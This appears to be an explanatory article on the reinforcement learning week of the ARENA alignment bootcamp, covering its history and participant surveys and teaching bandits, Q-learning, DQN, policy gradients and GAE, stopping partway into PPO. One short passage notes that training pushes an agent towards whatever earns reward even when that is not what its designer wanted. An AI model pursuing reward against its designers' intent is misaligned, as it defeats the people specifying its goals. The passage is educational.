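# The reinforcement learning chapter of the ARENA course: from bandits to RLHF

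## What the chapter teaches and why an alignment course includes it

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a machine learning bootcamp at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) for people who want to do technical work on AI safety. It lasts four to five weeks, and the first week is optional. Chapter 2 covers reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Participants spend a week on it, programming learning agents. They start with toy problems and finish with language models, which are the main reason a safety course covers RL.

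### Who takes the course and how the week runs

ARENA 8.0, held in May and June 2026, received 571 applications and started with 27 participants, of whom 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had doctorates or were working towards them, some in fields far from AI, such as epidemiology and particle physics. Eight had already worked in AI safety. Only four had worked for more than a year as professional software engineers, who made up a larger share of earlier cohorts.

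Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, take a coding test and sit an interview. ARENA pays for participants' travel, housing and food but offers no stipend. In its call for ARENA 9.0, it asked for good Python skills and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and said there would be about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. Applicants don't need to know any RL. On arrival, ARENA 8.0 participants rated their RL ability at 3.0 out of 10, lower than for any other subject on the course.

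A typical day opens with a lecture, after which participants program in pairs. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, Leon Lang (2025) says the pair programming lasts six to seven hours a day, and doubts that many people could keep that up alone. Partners take turns, so neither has to concentrate as hard the whole time. Most exercises isolate one small concept, and each comes with a solution and ratings for importance and difficulty. Lang, who took the course in person, advises trusting the importance ratings and ignoring the difficulty ratings. A learner who gets stuck on an important exercise should identify exactly what information is missing, take only that from the solution, and go back to the problem.

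In London, pairs who get stuck can also call a teaching assistant through Slack. Participants fill in a two-minute form at the end of each day, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with partners they work well with. Two guests spoke during the RL week of ARENA 8.0: Liza Tennant of Google DeepMind, who had taken the course a year earlier, and Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero of Meta.

### The basic ideas of reinforcement learning

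An *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, such as a program playing a video game. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on. At each step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each possible action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), which most of the theory behind the chapter assumes.

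The agent's goal is to collect a lot of reward over time, which can mean giving up some now. The quantity it tries to make large is the *return*:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A small change in γ can matter a lot. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later still counts for about 37% of its full value. With γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.01%, so the agent effectively ignores it.

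The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

A state's value is always relative to a policy. For example, an agent might start in the first square of a three-square corridor with an exit beyond the third, where leaving earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. If the agent always walks forward, it leaves on its third step, so the first square has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. If it randomly stands still half the time, that value drops to about 0.61.

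There is a quicker way to get the 0.81. The last square has a value of 1 for the agent that walks forward, the middle one 0.9 times that, and the first one 0.9 times that again. In general:

V(s) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

The Bellman equation for a policy relates the value of each state to the values of the states that follow it, so a learner can update one estimate using another instead of waiting for the full return. Much of the chapter covers methods that learn this way and fixes for the problems that result.

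Participants who come from other parts of machine learning mostly know supervised learning, the usual way to train an image classifier, in which every training example includes the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a reward, which grades the action it took but doesn't show whether another action would have been better. The reward may also come long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to work out which earlier action deserves the credit. And while a classifier learns from a fixed set of images, an RL agent learns from the data its own behaviour produces, so it never sees the results of actions it doesn't try. A bad policy therefore gathers bad data, and training on that data produces another bad policy.

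The reward is also the only part of this scheme that conveys what the designer wants. Training pushes the agent towards whatever earns reward, even if that isn't what the designer wanted. AI safety researchers worried about this problem long before anyone applied RL to chatbots.

### From seven days to one week

The chapter has changed since it was first written. In 2023, O'Rourke and Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, reported on ARENA 2.0, the second run of the bootcamp. They drew the curriculum from Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) run by the safety organisation Redwood Research, and feedback on the first run of ARENA. Like MLAB, ARENA 2.0 emphasised exercises so that participants would be able to use techniques rather than only read about them.

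ARENA 2.0 lasted six weeks, including seven days on RL. Participants began with some basic theory and then studied tabular learning, in which the program keeps a separate number for every state or every pair of state and action. They went on to deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network, and to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and discourages large changes. The last topic was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward learned from people's preferences.

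By ARENA 5.0, in spring 2025, the chapter had shrunk from seven days in 2023 to five, but it kept the core of the earlier material, at least in outline. ARENA moved it to the second week of the main programme, swapping it with the material on evaluating language models, and noticed no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either. The chapter covered the fundamentals of RL, the Gym and Gymnasium toolkits for simulated environments, policy gradients, PPO, deep Q-learning, RLHF, the Hugging Face libraries and fine-tuning language models. ARENA kept the same topics for ARENA 6.0 that autumn.

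Early in 2026, just after ARENA 7.0, ARENA completed the largest expansion of its material so far. Most of the new material went to other chapters, but the RL week gained exercises on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote for ARENA 8.0. In RLVR, an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes, replaces human preferences.

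The list of topics for ARENA 9.0, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, is shorter and focuses more on language models: fundamentals of RL, "vanilla" policy gradients, PPO, RLHF and RLVR, LoRA and GRPO. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a large model with less computation by training a small number of added parameters. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is related to PPO and scores each of a model's answers against its other answers to the same question. The list omits DQN, but ARENA may still teach it. According to the same announcement, the structure will be broadly like that of ARENA 8.0, which included deep Q-learning, and "fundamentals of RL" could easily cover it.

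The following sections base their claims about the chapter on ARENA's announcements and impact reports, Quarel's published slides, and accounts by people who have worked through the course. Explanations of the methods come from the original papers, but a technique's appearance in a paper is not evidence that participants build it.

### The stated aim, and an objection to it

ARENA has described the week's purpose in almost the same words since ARENA 5.0. Participants should come to understand classical and deep RL methods, and how developers apply RLHF to language models as "the dominant alignment method used today". The goal of understanding RLHF justifies teaching the other RL methods, because someone who wants to know what RLHF does to a model has to know what PPO does, and PPO makes little sense without policies, returns and values.

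RLHF trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly, and researchers disagree about whether that amounts to aligning it. Lang complained in 2025 that a course with alignment in its name has "almost no content on how to align AI systems". Lang's one exception was the stage of RLHF in which the model trains against the reward. Lang found nothing on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and nothing yet on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned.

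A commenter replied that people can learn about alignment from other programmes, such as the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, and then come to ARENA for the skills. The commenter accepted the description but denied that it was a fault, which seems about right given what ARENA is for. ARENA's stated mission is to provide engineering skills, community and confidence, and it advertises mainly where people already know something about AI safety.

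A drawback of teaching people to implement PPO is that they can do so for any employer. ARENA acknowledges that its skills apply equally to general AI development, and it addresses this by selecting applicants who seem likely to go into safety. But the exercises are free online, so anyone can use them without going through this selection.

Part of the objection is now out of date. The early 2026 expansion added a chapter called Alignment Science, with exercise sets on emergent misalignment, the science of misalignment, interpreting reasoning models, "LLM psychology" and investigator agents. ARENA 8.0 also included material on AI control. Judging by their titles, though, the new sets are mostly about studying misalignment and less about training a model without it. Scalable oversight was still among the topics ARENA 8.0 participants most often requested. Because the new chapter is outside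 the RL week, RLHF and RLVR are still the parts of the RL chapter most directly related to alignment.

A former participant and teaching assistant makes a more radical complaint in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, arguing that the skills ARENA teaches are not what holds AI safety back and that the programme should move from teaching to short research projects. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall had called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for anyone starting a career in the field. Both could be true, since a beginner may be unable to get a first job without engineering skills while the field as a whole is short of something else. There is also some sign that the needed skills are shifting. Some ARENA 8.0 participants asked for scalable oversight, and others wanted to learn to work with coding agents, which can take over some of the programming that the exercises have people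 do by hand.

### What the surveys show

The first published ratings of the chapter were lukewarm. In O'Rourke and McDougall's survey on ARENA 2.0, which had 16 responses, the RL chapter got a median of 6 out of 10 for "well-structured material" and 7 for being intellectually challenging. The chapter on transformers and interpretability got 9 for both. They attributed much of the difference to fewer people having tested the later chapters before the course began.

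From ARENA 5.0 onwards, the reports give a different measure. Participants rate their RL ability before the course and on its last day. They also rate their grasp of the core concepts (such as MDPs, policies and Bellman equations) and estimate how long they would have taken to learn the week's content to the same standard alone.

| Run | Participants | RL confidence, before and after | Core concepts, before and after | Estimated weeks to learn alone |
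|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 4.5 → 8.4 | 2.7 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 5.6 → 8.5 | 3.3 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 9.1 | 3.0 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 4.0 → 8.1 | 3.3 |

Ratings are means out of 10. No impact report on ARENA 9.0 had turned up by early December 2026, a month after its scheduled end.

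In every run, confidence rose by roughly three points. This is decent evidence that people leave feeling more capable than when they arrived, and that the effect isn't limited to one cohort. It is much weaker evidence of improved skill, because nobody took a test. There was also no control group of similar people who spent the same weeks another way, such as doing the free exercises at home, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bootcamp.

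It is unclear whether the ratings overstate or understate how much participants learned. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said they hadn't known at the start how much there was to know, so their opening scores were too high and the measured gain was too small. ARENA then asked ARENA 7.0 participants how well they had judged themselves five weeks earlier, and the answers split roughly evenly between too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought they had been about right. But people who have just enjoyed five weeks of free food and good company may also give generous final ratings, which would make the gain look too large. Comparisons between runs are even less reliable. ARENA 7.0 had the highest final scores, but it also had the highest starting scores, which ARENA attributes partly to participants who already knew some RL.

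The estimates of how long the material would take to learn alone are guesses, because the participants who made them had attended the bootcamp instead. For ARENA 8.0, the RL estimate of 3.3 weeks was the highest of any week on the course, so participants at least thought this material would be the hardest to learn alone. Learning it alone is possible. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, describes working through the course without the bootcamp and rates the experience 9 out of 10, but warns that studying alone can get isolating. One ARENA 8.0 participant thought the main benefit of the bootcamp was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen", rather than speed. If that is common, the most likely result of studying alone is giving up, which an estimate in weeks doesn't account for.

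In written comments, around ten of the 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 criticised the morning lectures, most often because they felt rushed, and RL came up in particular. About as many praised the lectures, and several singled out the RL ones for their clarity. Suggestions included longer lectures with less pair programming, reading the material before the session, and a short map of the concepts the evening before. Eight of the 26 named RL as their favourite part of the course, one fewer than chose interpretability.

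## Choosing actions by estimated value: bandits, Q-learning and DQN

An agent can choose actions by estimating the return from each one and taking the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun* (Quarel, 2023) builds up to DQN from this idea, starting with a problem that has only one state. Quarel gave the talk at ARENA 2.0, so the slides show what ARENA taught in lectures that year and may not match the current exercises.

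### Bandits

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or "arms", each with its own unknown distribution of payouts. The agent pulls one arm at a time and tries to collect as much as it can. Its estimate of an arm's worth, Q(a), is the average payout from that arm so far. It doesn't have to store every payout, because after the Nth pull of an arm it can update the average with the latest reward r:

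Q(a) ← Q(a) + (1/N)(r − Q(a))

Each update moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards a target. SARSA and Q-learning, described below, use the same form of update with different targets.

A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on half its pulls and arm B on 80%, and otherwise they give 0. The agent tries each once, and gets a reward from A but not from B. B's average stays at 0 and A's can never fall that far, so the agent never pulls B again. This happens one time in ten. The greedy strategy does worse with more arms. In a standard textbook test on 2,000 random ten-armed bandits, it found the best arm only about a third of the time.

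The simplest fix is *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε the agent pulls a random arm, and otherwise it pulls the one with the highest average. Every arm keeps getting tried, so the averages eventually become accurate. But the random pulls are spread evenly, so an arm that has proved terrible gets as many as one that has barely been tried. The exploration also never stops. With ten arms and ε = 0.1, the agent pulls the best arm at most 91% of the time, even after the averages are accurate.

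The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule directs exploration towards the arms the agent knows least about. At step t, it pulls the arm with the highest score:

Q(a) + c·√(ln t / N(a))

N(a) is the number of times the agent has pulled arm a, and c sets how much it explores. The error in an average shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In an example with t = 100 and c = 2, arm A averages 0.6 after 80 pulls and arm B averages 0.5 after 20. A scores 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 and B scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the agent pulls B despite its lower average. If neither average changed, it would pull B about 36 times in a row before going back to A.

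The logarithm keeps growing, so a neglected arm's bonus eventually becomes large enough for the agent to pull it again. Quarel justifies the choice of function with "ln t is optimal because math", and recommends c = 2. That value suits rewards of around 1. If rewards were in the hundreds, a bonus of about 1 would hardly affect the choice. The agent also needs to try every arm once before using the formula, which would otherwise divide by zero.

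### The Gym interface

In a bandit, an action affects only the immediate reward. In most environments it also changes the situation the agent faces next, and the program needs a way to represent that change. OpenAI's Gym library became the standard way to do this. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library of the same name as an updated and maintained version of Gym. The new library keeps Gym's basic design.

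An environment's two main functions are `reset` and `step`. Calling `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation, which is whatever the agent can see of the state. Calling `step` with an action moves the simulation forward by one step. In the current version, `step` returns the new observation, the reward, two flags called `terminated` and `truncated`, and extra information for debugging. Training is a loop in which the agent picks an action, calls `step`, learns from the result and calls `reset` when either flag is true. The example program in Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* picks actions at random, and replacing that one line lets an agent choose them instead.

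The agent therefore sees only samples, which are the outcomes of actions it has taken, and can't look up the probabilities of all the possible outcomes. A programmer who knows those probabilities can find the best policy without trial and error.

### When the environment is known

For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation from the previous section gives one linear equation per state. Solving these equations together is called *policy evaluation*. *Policy improvement* then changes the policy to choose, in each state, the action with the highest expected reward plus discounted next value. *Policy iteration* alternates the two until the policy stops changing.

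The three-square corridor from the previous section shows how this works. The agent can walk forward or stand still, walking out of the last square earns 1, and γ is 0.9. The initial policy is to always stand still, so every square is worth 0. Walking from the last square would earn 1, so the improvement step changes the action there. In the other two squares both actions are worth 0, so the policy there stays the same. Evaluating the new policy gives the last square a value of 1. Walking from the middle square is then worth 0.9, so the action there changes in the second round. The first square's action changes in the third round, and nothing changes in the fourth. The values are now 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

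Each round gives a better policy unless the policy is already optimal, and a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the process has to end at an optimal one. The values of that policy satisfy the *optimal Bellman equation*:

V\*(s) = maxₐ E[rₜ₊₁ + γV\*(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The maximum makes these equations nonlinear, so they can't be solved in one step like the equations for a fixed policy. Policy iteration avoids this problem, but it requires knowing the environment's probabilities and having few enough states to sweep through. Q-learning doesn't need the probabilities, and DQN also doesn't need to visit every state.

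### Learning from experience: SARSA and Q-learning

Without the probabilities, the agent can use what actually happened in place of the average over what might have. After each step it computes the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then adds αδ to V(sₜ), where α is the learning rate. Say the agent in the corridor values the middle square at 0.5 and the last at 0.8. It walks from the middle square to the last and gets no reward. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the error is 0.22, and with α = 0.1 the middle square's value rises to 0.522. The target was wrong, since the last square is worth 1. Updating an estimate towards another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It works here because the agent corrects the last square's value whenever it leaves the corridor, and the correction then spreads backwards.

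To choose an action using state values, the agent would have to know where each action leads. It therefore learns *Q-values* instead. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With a table of Q-values, the agent can choose an action by finding the largest entry for the current state.

SARSA and Q-learning both fill in such a table, usually while acting epsilon-greedily. They differ only in the target:

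- SARSA: rₜ₊₁ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)
- Q-learning: rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action the agent takes next to update its value estimates, even if that action was random. Q-learning uses the best next action according to the table, whether or not the agent takes it.

The *cliff walk*, a textbook example included in Gymnasium, shows why this matters. The agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between the corners are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge.

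Suppose the agent takes a step beside the cliff, and the current Q-value of that step is −5. The reward is −1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting. In the next square the best action is worth −4, but the agent explores and picks one worth −100. Q-learning's target is −1 − 4 = −5, so the Q-value stays at −5. SARSA's target is −1 − 100 = −101, so the Q-value drops by a tenth of the difference, to −14.6.

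After many such updates, SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge, while Q-learning learns the shortest one. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square. The usual layout has ten squares beside the cliff, so the agent has roughly a one-in-five chance of falling on each crossing. SARSA therefore collects more reward during training, even though Q-learning's route is better for an agent that takes no random actions. The better choice depends on whether falls during training matter and whether the random actions will stop afterwards.

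SARSA is an *on-policy* method because it learns the value of the policy it is following, including its exploration. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns the value of the greedy policy while following another. It can therefore learn from old experience, which DQN relies on.

### What it takes to converge

With a table, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps updating every pair of state and action for ever and the learning rate shrinks at the right speed. If αₜ is the learning rate at a pair's tth update, the usual conditions are:

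Σαₜ = ∞ and Σαₜ² < ∞

The first condition makes the steps large enough in total to overcome a bad starting estimate, and the second makes them shrink enough for the estimates to settle. A rate of 1/t meets both conditions, but a constant rate such as 0.1 fails the second, so the estimates keep fluctuating in a random environment. Programmers still mostly use constant rates, because learning can be very slow with rates that meet both conditions.

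Quarel also says SARSA is guaranteed to reach the optimal Q-values under unspecified "niceness" conditions. This is true only if those conditions include ε shrinking to zero, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. With ε fixed at 0.1, SARSA learns values for an agent that acts randomly a tenth of the time, and on the cliff walk these values favour a different route from the optimal one.

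There is a plainer slip in the slides' equation for the optimal Q-values, which omits the discount factor. It should read:

Q\*(s, a) = E[rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(sₜ₊₁, a′) | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The next slide includes the γ, but code copied from the faulty version would give every square in the corridor a value of 1. The agent would then have no reason to move, because standing still would be worth as much as walking.

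### Building DQN on CartPole

CartPole is a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to the top. The agent sees four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two actions, pushing the cart left or right. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, it earns a reward of 1 for every step, including the last, and each episode starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, which is ten seconds of simulated time. (Quarel lists the observable range of the pole's angle as ±28 degrees where the documentation has ±24, but the episode is over long before either.)

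A table is no use here because the four numbers vary continuously and the agent will almost never see the same state twice. DQN's neural network takes in the four numbers and outputs two Q-values, one for each push. Similar states get similar outputs, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to others it hasn't visited.

Training the network on each step as it happens tends to work poorly. Consecutive steps are a fiftieth of a second apart and look nearly identical, whereas the usual training methods work best on varied, independent examples. DQN therefore stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state and whether the episode terminated) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it, which also lets it use each transition many times. Some transitions come from a much older policy, but Q-learning can still learn from them because its target doesn't depend on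 which action the agent took next.

Bootstrapping causes a different problem. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, and that state closely resembles the current one. An update that raises one estimate is likely to raise the other, which raises the target, and the numbers can run away. DQN computes its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays frozen for a while before the program refreshes it. For a transition i, the target is:

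yᵢ = rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′ᵢ, a′; θ_target), or just rᵢ if the episode terminated

The loss is the average squared gap between target and prediction over a batch of N transitions:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ))²

Each training step adjusts the main network's weights θ to reduce this loss while leaving the target network alone.

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the target network gives the better action in the next state a value of 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the pole fell on that step, there is no future reward to add, so the target is 1.

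Reaching the time limit should be treated differently from a fall. An agent that reaches step 500 with the pole upright hasn't failed and would have kept earning rewards if the episode had continued, so its target should still be 50.5. The four observations don't show how much time has passed, so a target of 1 would teach the network that a well-balanced pole is sometimes about to fall. This mistake matters only once the agent is good enough to reach the limit. With γ = 0.99, balancing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If one transition in every 500 counts as a fall, that drops to about 83 on average, and the targets get noisier.

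Gymnasium therefore sets one flag, `terminated`, when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and another, `truncated`, when time runs out. The program should call `reset` after either one, but only `terminated` should remove the future value from the target. As Towers and colleagues point out, the original Gym didn't clearly separate the two. Quarel's slides don't either; they count the 500-step limit as a termination and drop the future value whenever an episode is "done". Sometimes a deadline is part of the task, as in Towers and colleagues' example of a race with a fixed number of laps, where it doesn't matter if the car would crash just after the finish line. If the deadline is a number of steps, the agent also needs to see the time, which a Gymnasium wrapper can add to the observation.

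Quarel follows CartPole with a variation called SpinnyPole, in which the agent should spin the pole as fast as possible without leaving the track. The slide gives the reward as "???", so the reward function still has to be designed. The slide also keeps CartPole's rule that the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, presumably by accident, since that rule would end the episode before the pole could spin.

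### How DQN goes wrong

Many bugs in DQN don't crash the program, but the agent fails to learn. The most useful things to plot are the length of each episode and the average predicted Q-value. On CartPole, random pushes keep the pole up for around 20 steps, and with γ = 0.99 no true Q-value can exceed 100, which gives a baseline for the first plot and an upper limit for the second.

| What the plots show | Likely cause | What to check |
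|---|---|---|
| Episodes stay at around 20 steps | The agent is still acting randomly, or the network isn't training | Whether ε is falling and the weights are changing |
| Episodes settle at around 10 steps | The agent always pushes the same way | The mix of actions, and whether ε fell too early |
| Episodes stay short while Q-values approach 100 | The target ignores falls | Whether the target after a fall is exactly 1 |
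| Q-values climb far past 100 | Estimates are inflating each other | Whether targets come from the frozen copy, and whether the learning rate is too high |
| Episodes reach 500 steps, then get much shorter | Recent successes have pushed the falls out of the buffer, or updates are too large | Buffer size, learning rate and handling of the time limit |

The third row is the easiest to misread because the Q-values look normal. If the program never sets the future value to zero after a fall, every state satisfies V = 1 + 0.99V, so V = 100 however badly the agent plays. The network is then correctly predicting the return for an environment where rewards continue after a fall.

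Unlike in supervised learning, the loss is a poor guide to progress here. As the agent balances for longer, the Q-values grow from near 0 towards 100 and the errors can grow with them, so the loss may rise while the agent improves. Episode lengths from training can also mislead, because some of the actions are random. Separate episodes with ε set to zero give a better measure, and repeating the training with several random seeds helps show whether a good result was luck.

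Q-learning can go wrong even when the code is correct. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so Q-learning overestimates values. *Double Q-learning* reduces this by using one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to value it. Exploration can also fail. CartPole gives a reward at every step, but in Mountain Car, another simple Gymnasium environment, an agent that explores at random may never reach the goal, so it has nothing to learn from and its learning curve stays flat.

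### From Atari to the ARENA surveys

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced DQN in 2013 and trained networks to play video games from pixels. Their 2015 paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added the separate target network and tested the method on 49 Atari games. Quarel lists both as further reading, along with Rainbow, in which Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined six later improvements to DQN, including a form of double Q-learning, and got the best Atari results up to then. CartPole needs none of these improvements, and the four numbers an agent observes are much easier to learn from than pixels, so a working CartPole agent shows that someone understands the algorithm but not that they could reproduce the Atari results.

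ARENA asks participants how confident they are that they could build a DQN agent. The average rose from 4.2 to 7.6 out of 10 in ARENA 6.0, from 6.1 to 9.3 in ARENA 7.0, where some people already knew RL, and from 3.3 to 7.9 in ARENA 8.0. These are self-ratings, with the limits described earlier, but they concern a specific task. In ARENA 8.0, confidence rose by 4.6 points for building a DQN agent and by 3.0 points for RL in general. This difference would make sense if participants had just built a DQN agent and had also learned how much more RL there is.

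## Training a policy directly: policy gradients and PPO

DQN chooses an action by comparing the Q-values of all available actions. This is easy in CartPole, which has only two actions, but awkward when the action is a motor torque that can take any value. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO, instead train a network with weights θ to output action probabilities directly. They adjust θ so that actions that turned out well become more likely.

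When there are only a few possible actions, the network gives each one a score, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. For a continuous action such as a torque, the network can output the mean of a normal distribution, from which the agent samples.

Quarel's slides contain a derivation of the policy gradient, followed by a warning that the rest is less certain. On the page that hosts them, Quarel tells readers not to trust the PPO material, which the ARENA 2.0 talks didn't end up using. The original papers are the safer source for PPO's formulas.

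### Deriving the policy gradient

Let τ be a *trajectory*, meaning everything that happens in one episode, and let G(τ) be its total reward, with no discounting for now. The agent wants to maximise the average:

J(θ) = E[G(τ)] = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) G(τ)

Differentiating this gives a sum of ∇P(τ; θ) G(τ) over all possible trajectories. The agent can't add up all of them, and without a probability in front of each term it can't estimate the sum by playing some episodes and averaging. The *log-derivative trick* puts the probability back. The derivative of log P is ∇P/P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore:

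∇J(θ) = E[∇log P(τ; θ) G(τ)]

The reward appears here only as a multiplier. Nothing differentiates it, so it can come from a game score or a human judgement.

A trajectory's probability is a product, over all steps, of the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability T of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ; θ) = Σₜ [log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) + log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)]

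(The probability of the starting state would add one more term without θ.) Changing θ changes what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so the gradient of the second term is zero:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) G(τ)]

This is the "vanilla" policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE. The agent can estimate it without knowing any transition probabilities.

The formula still credits each action with the whole episode's reward, including what the agent earned before taking it. To remove the earlier rewards, start from the fact that the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to 1, whatever θ is. The gradient of that sum is zero, and the log-derivative trick turns it into an average:

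E[∇log π_θ(a|s)] = Σₐ ∇π_θ(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The average stays at zero if we multiply by any number that is already fixed when the agent picks its action. Earlier rewards are already fixed by then, so they only add noise to the estimate. OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the full proof. Once we drop the earlier rewards, each action's multiplier is the total reward that follows it, which on average is the Q-value.

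The same fact allows the subtraction of a *baseline* b(s), which can depend on the state but not on the action:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − b(sₜ))]

Suppose a bandit has two arms, where A always gives a reward of 101 and B always gives 99. The policy has a single weight θ and pulls A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 it pulls each arm half the time, and ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a pull of A gives a gradient estimate of 50.5 and a pull of B gives −49.5. Their average is 0.5, the correct gradient, but each estimate is off by 50. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the rewards makes both estimates exactly right, since 0.5 × 1 and −0.5 × −1 both equal 0.5. A badly chosen baseline makes the noise worse. With a baseline of 1,000, the average is still 0.5, but each estimate is off by 450.

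The usual choice is the state's value, V(s). The multiplier is then the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive for actions better than the policy's average and negative for worse ones. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that this choice gives almost the lowest possible variance. The agent doesn't know V, so it learns an estimate. The policy network is the *actor*, and the network that estimates V is the *critic*.

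### Generalised advantage estimation

The simplest estimate of the advantage is the temporal-difference error from the previous section, δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). It depends on the randomness of only one step, so its variance is low, but it is biased if the critic is wrong. Another option is the actual return minus V(sₜ). This uses the critic only as a baseline, so the critic's errors cause no bias, but the estimate depends on the randomness of every later step.

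Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a compromise between the two. It averages estimates that use one real reward, two real rewards and so on before relying on the critic, and gives each a weight λ times the one before. The average simplifies to:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ = 0 gives the temporal-difference error, and λ = 1 gives the return minus the value. If an episode's last three errors are 1, 0 and −1, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the advantage at the first of these steps is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.75. It would be 1 with λ = 0 and 0 with λ = 1.

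Code usually computes the advantages backwards from the last step, using Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁. In the example this gives −1, then −0.5, then 0.75. This form also avoids a misprint that appears in both the PPO paper and Quarel's slides. For a batch of T steps, they multiply the last error by γλ to the power T − t + 1, but the power should be T − t − 1. Code with the misprint would give 0.9375 in the example instead of 0.75.

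Both γ and λ reduce noise by giving less weight to the distant future. But γ < 1 biases the gradient of the undiscounted total reward even with a perfect critic, while λ < 1 does so only when the critic is inaccurate. In experiments, Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

### Several updates from one batch

The policy gradient formula assumes that the current policy generated the data. After a single update the policy has changed, so strictly speaking the agent should throw the data away and collect more, which is slow. Taking repeated steps on the same batch with the vanilla objective often changes the policy far too much.

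*Importance sampling* corrects for part of the mismatch by weighting each action by how much more likely it has become:

ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

(The PPO paper writes this ratio as r, which is easy to confuse with the reward.) If the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The new objective, usually called the *surrogate*, is:

L(θ) = E[ρₜ(θ) Âₜ]

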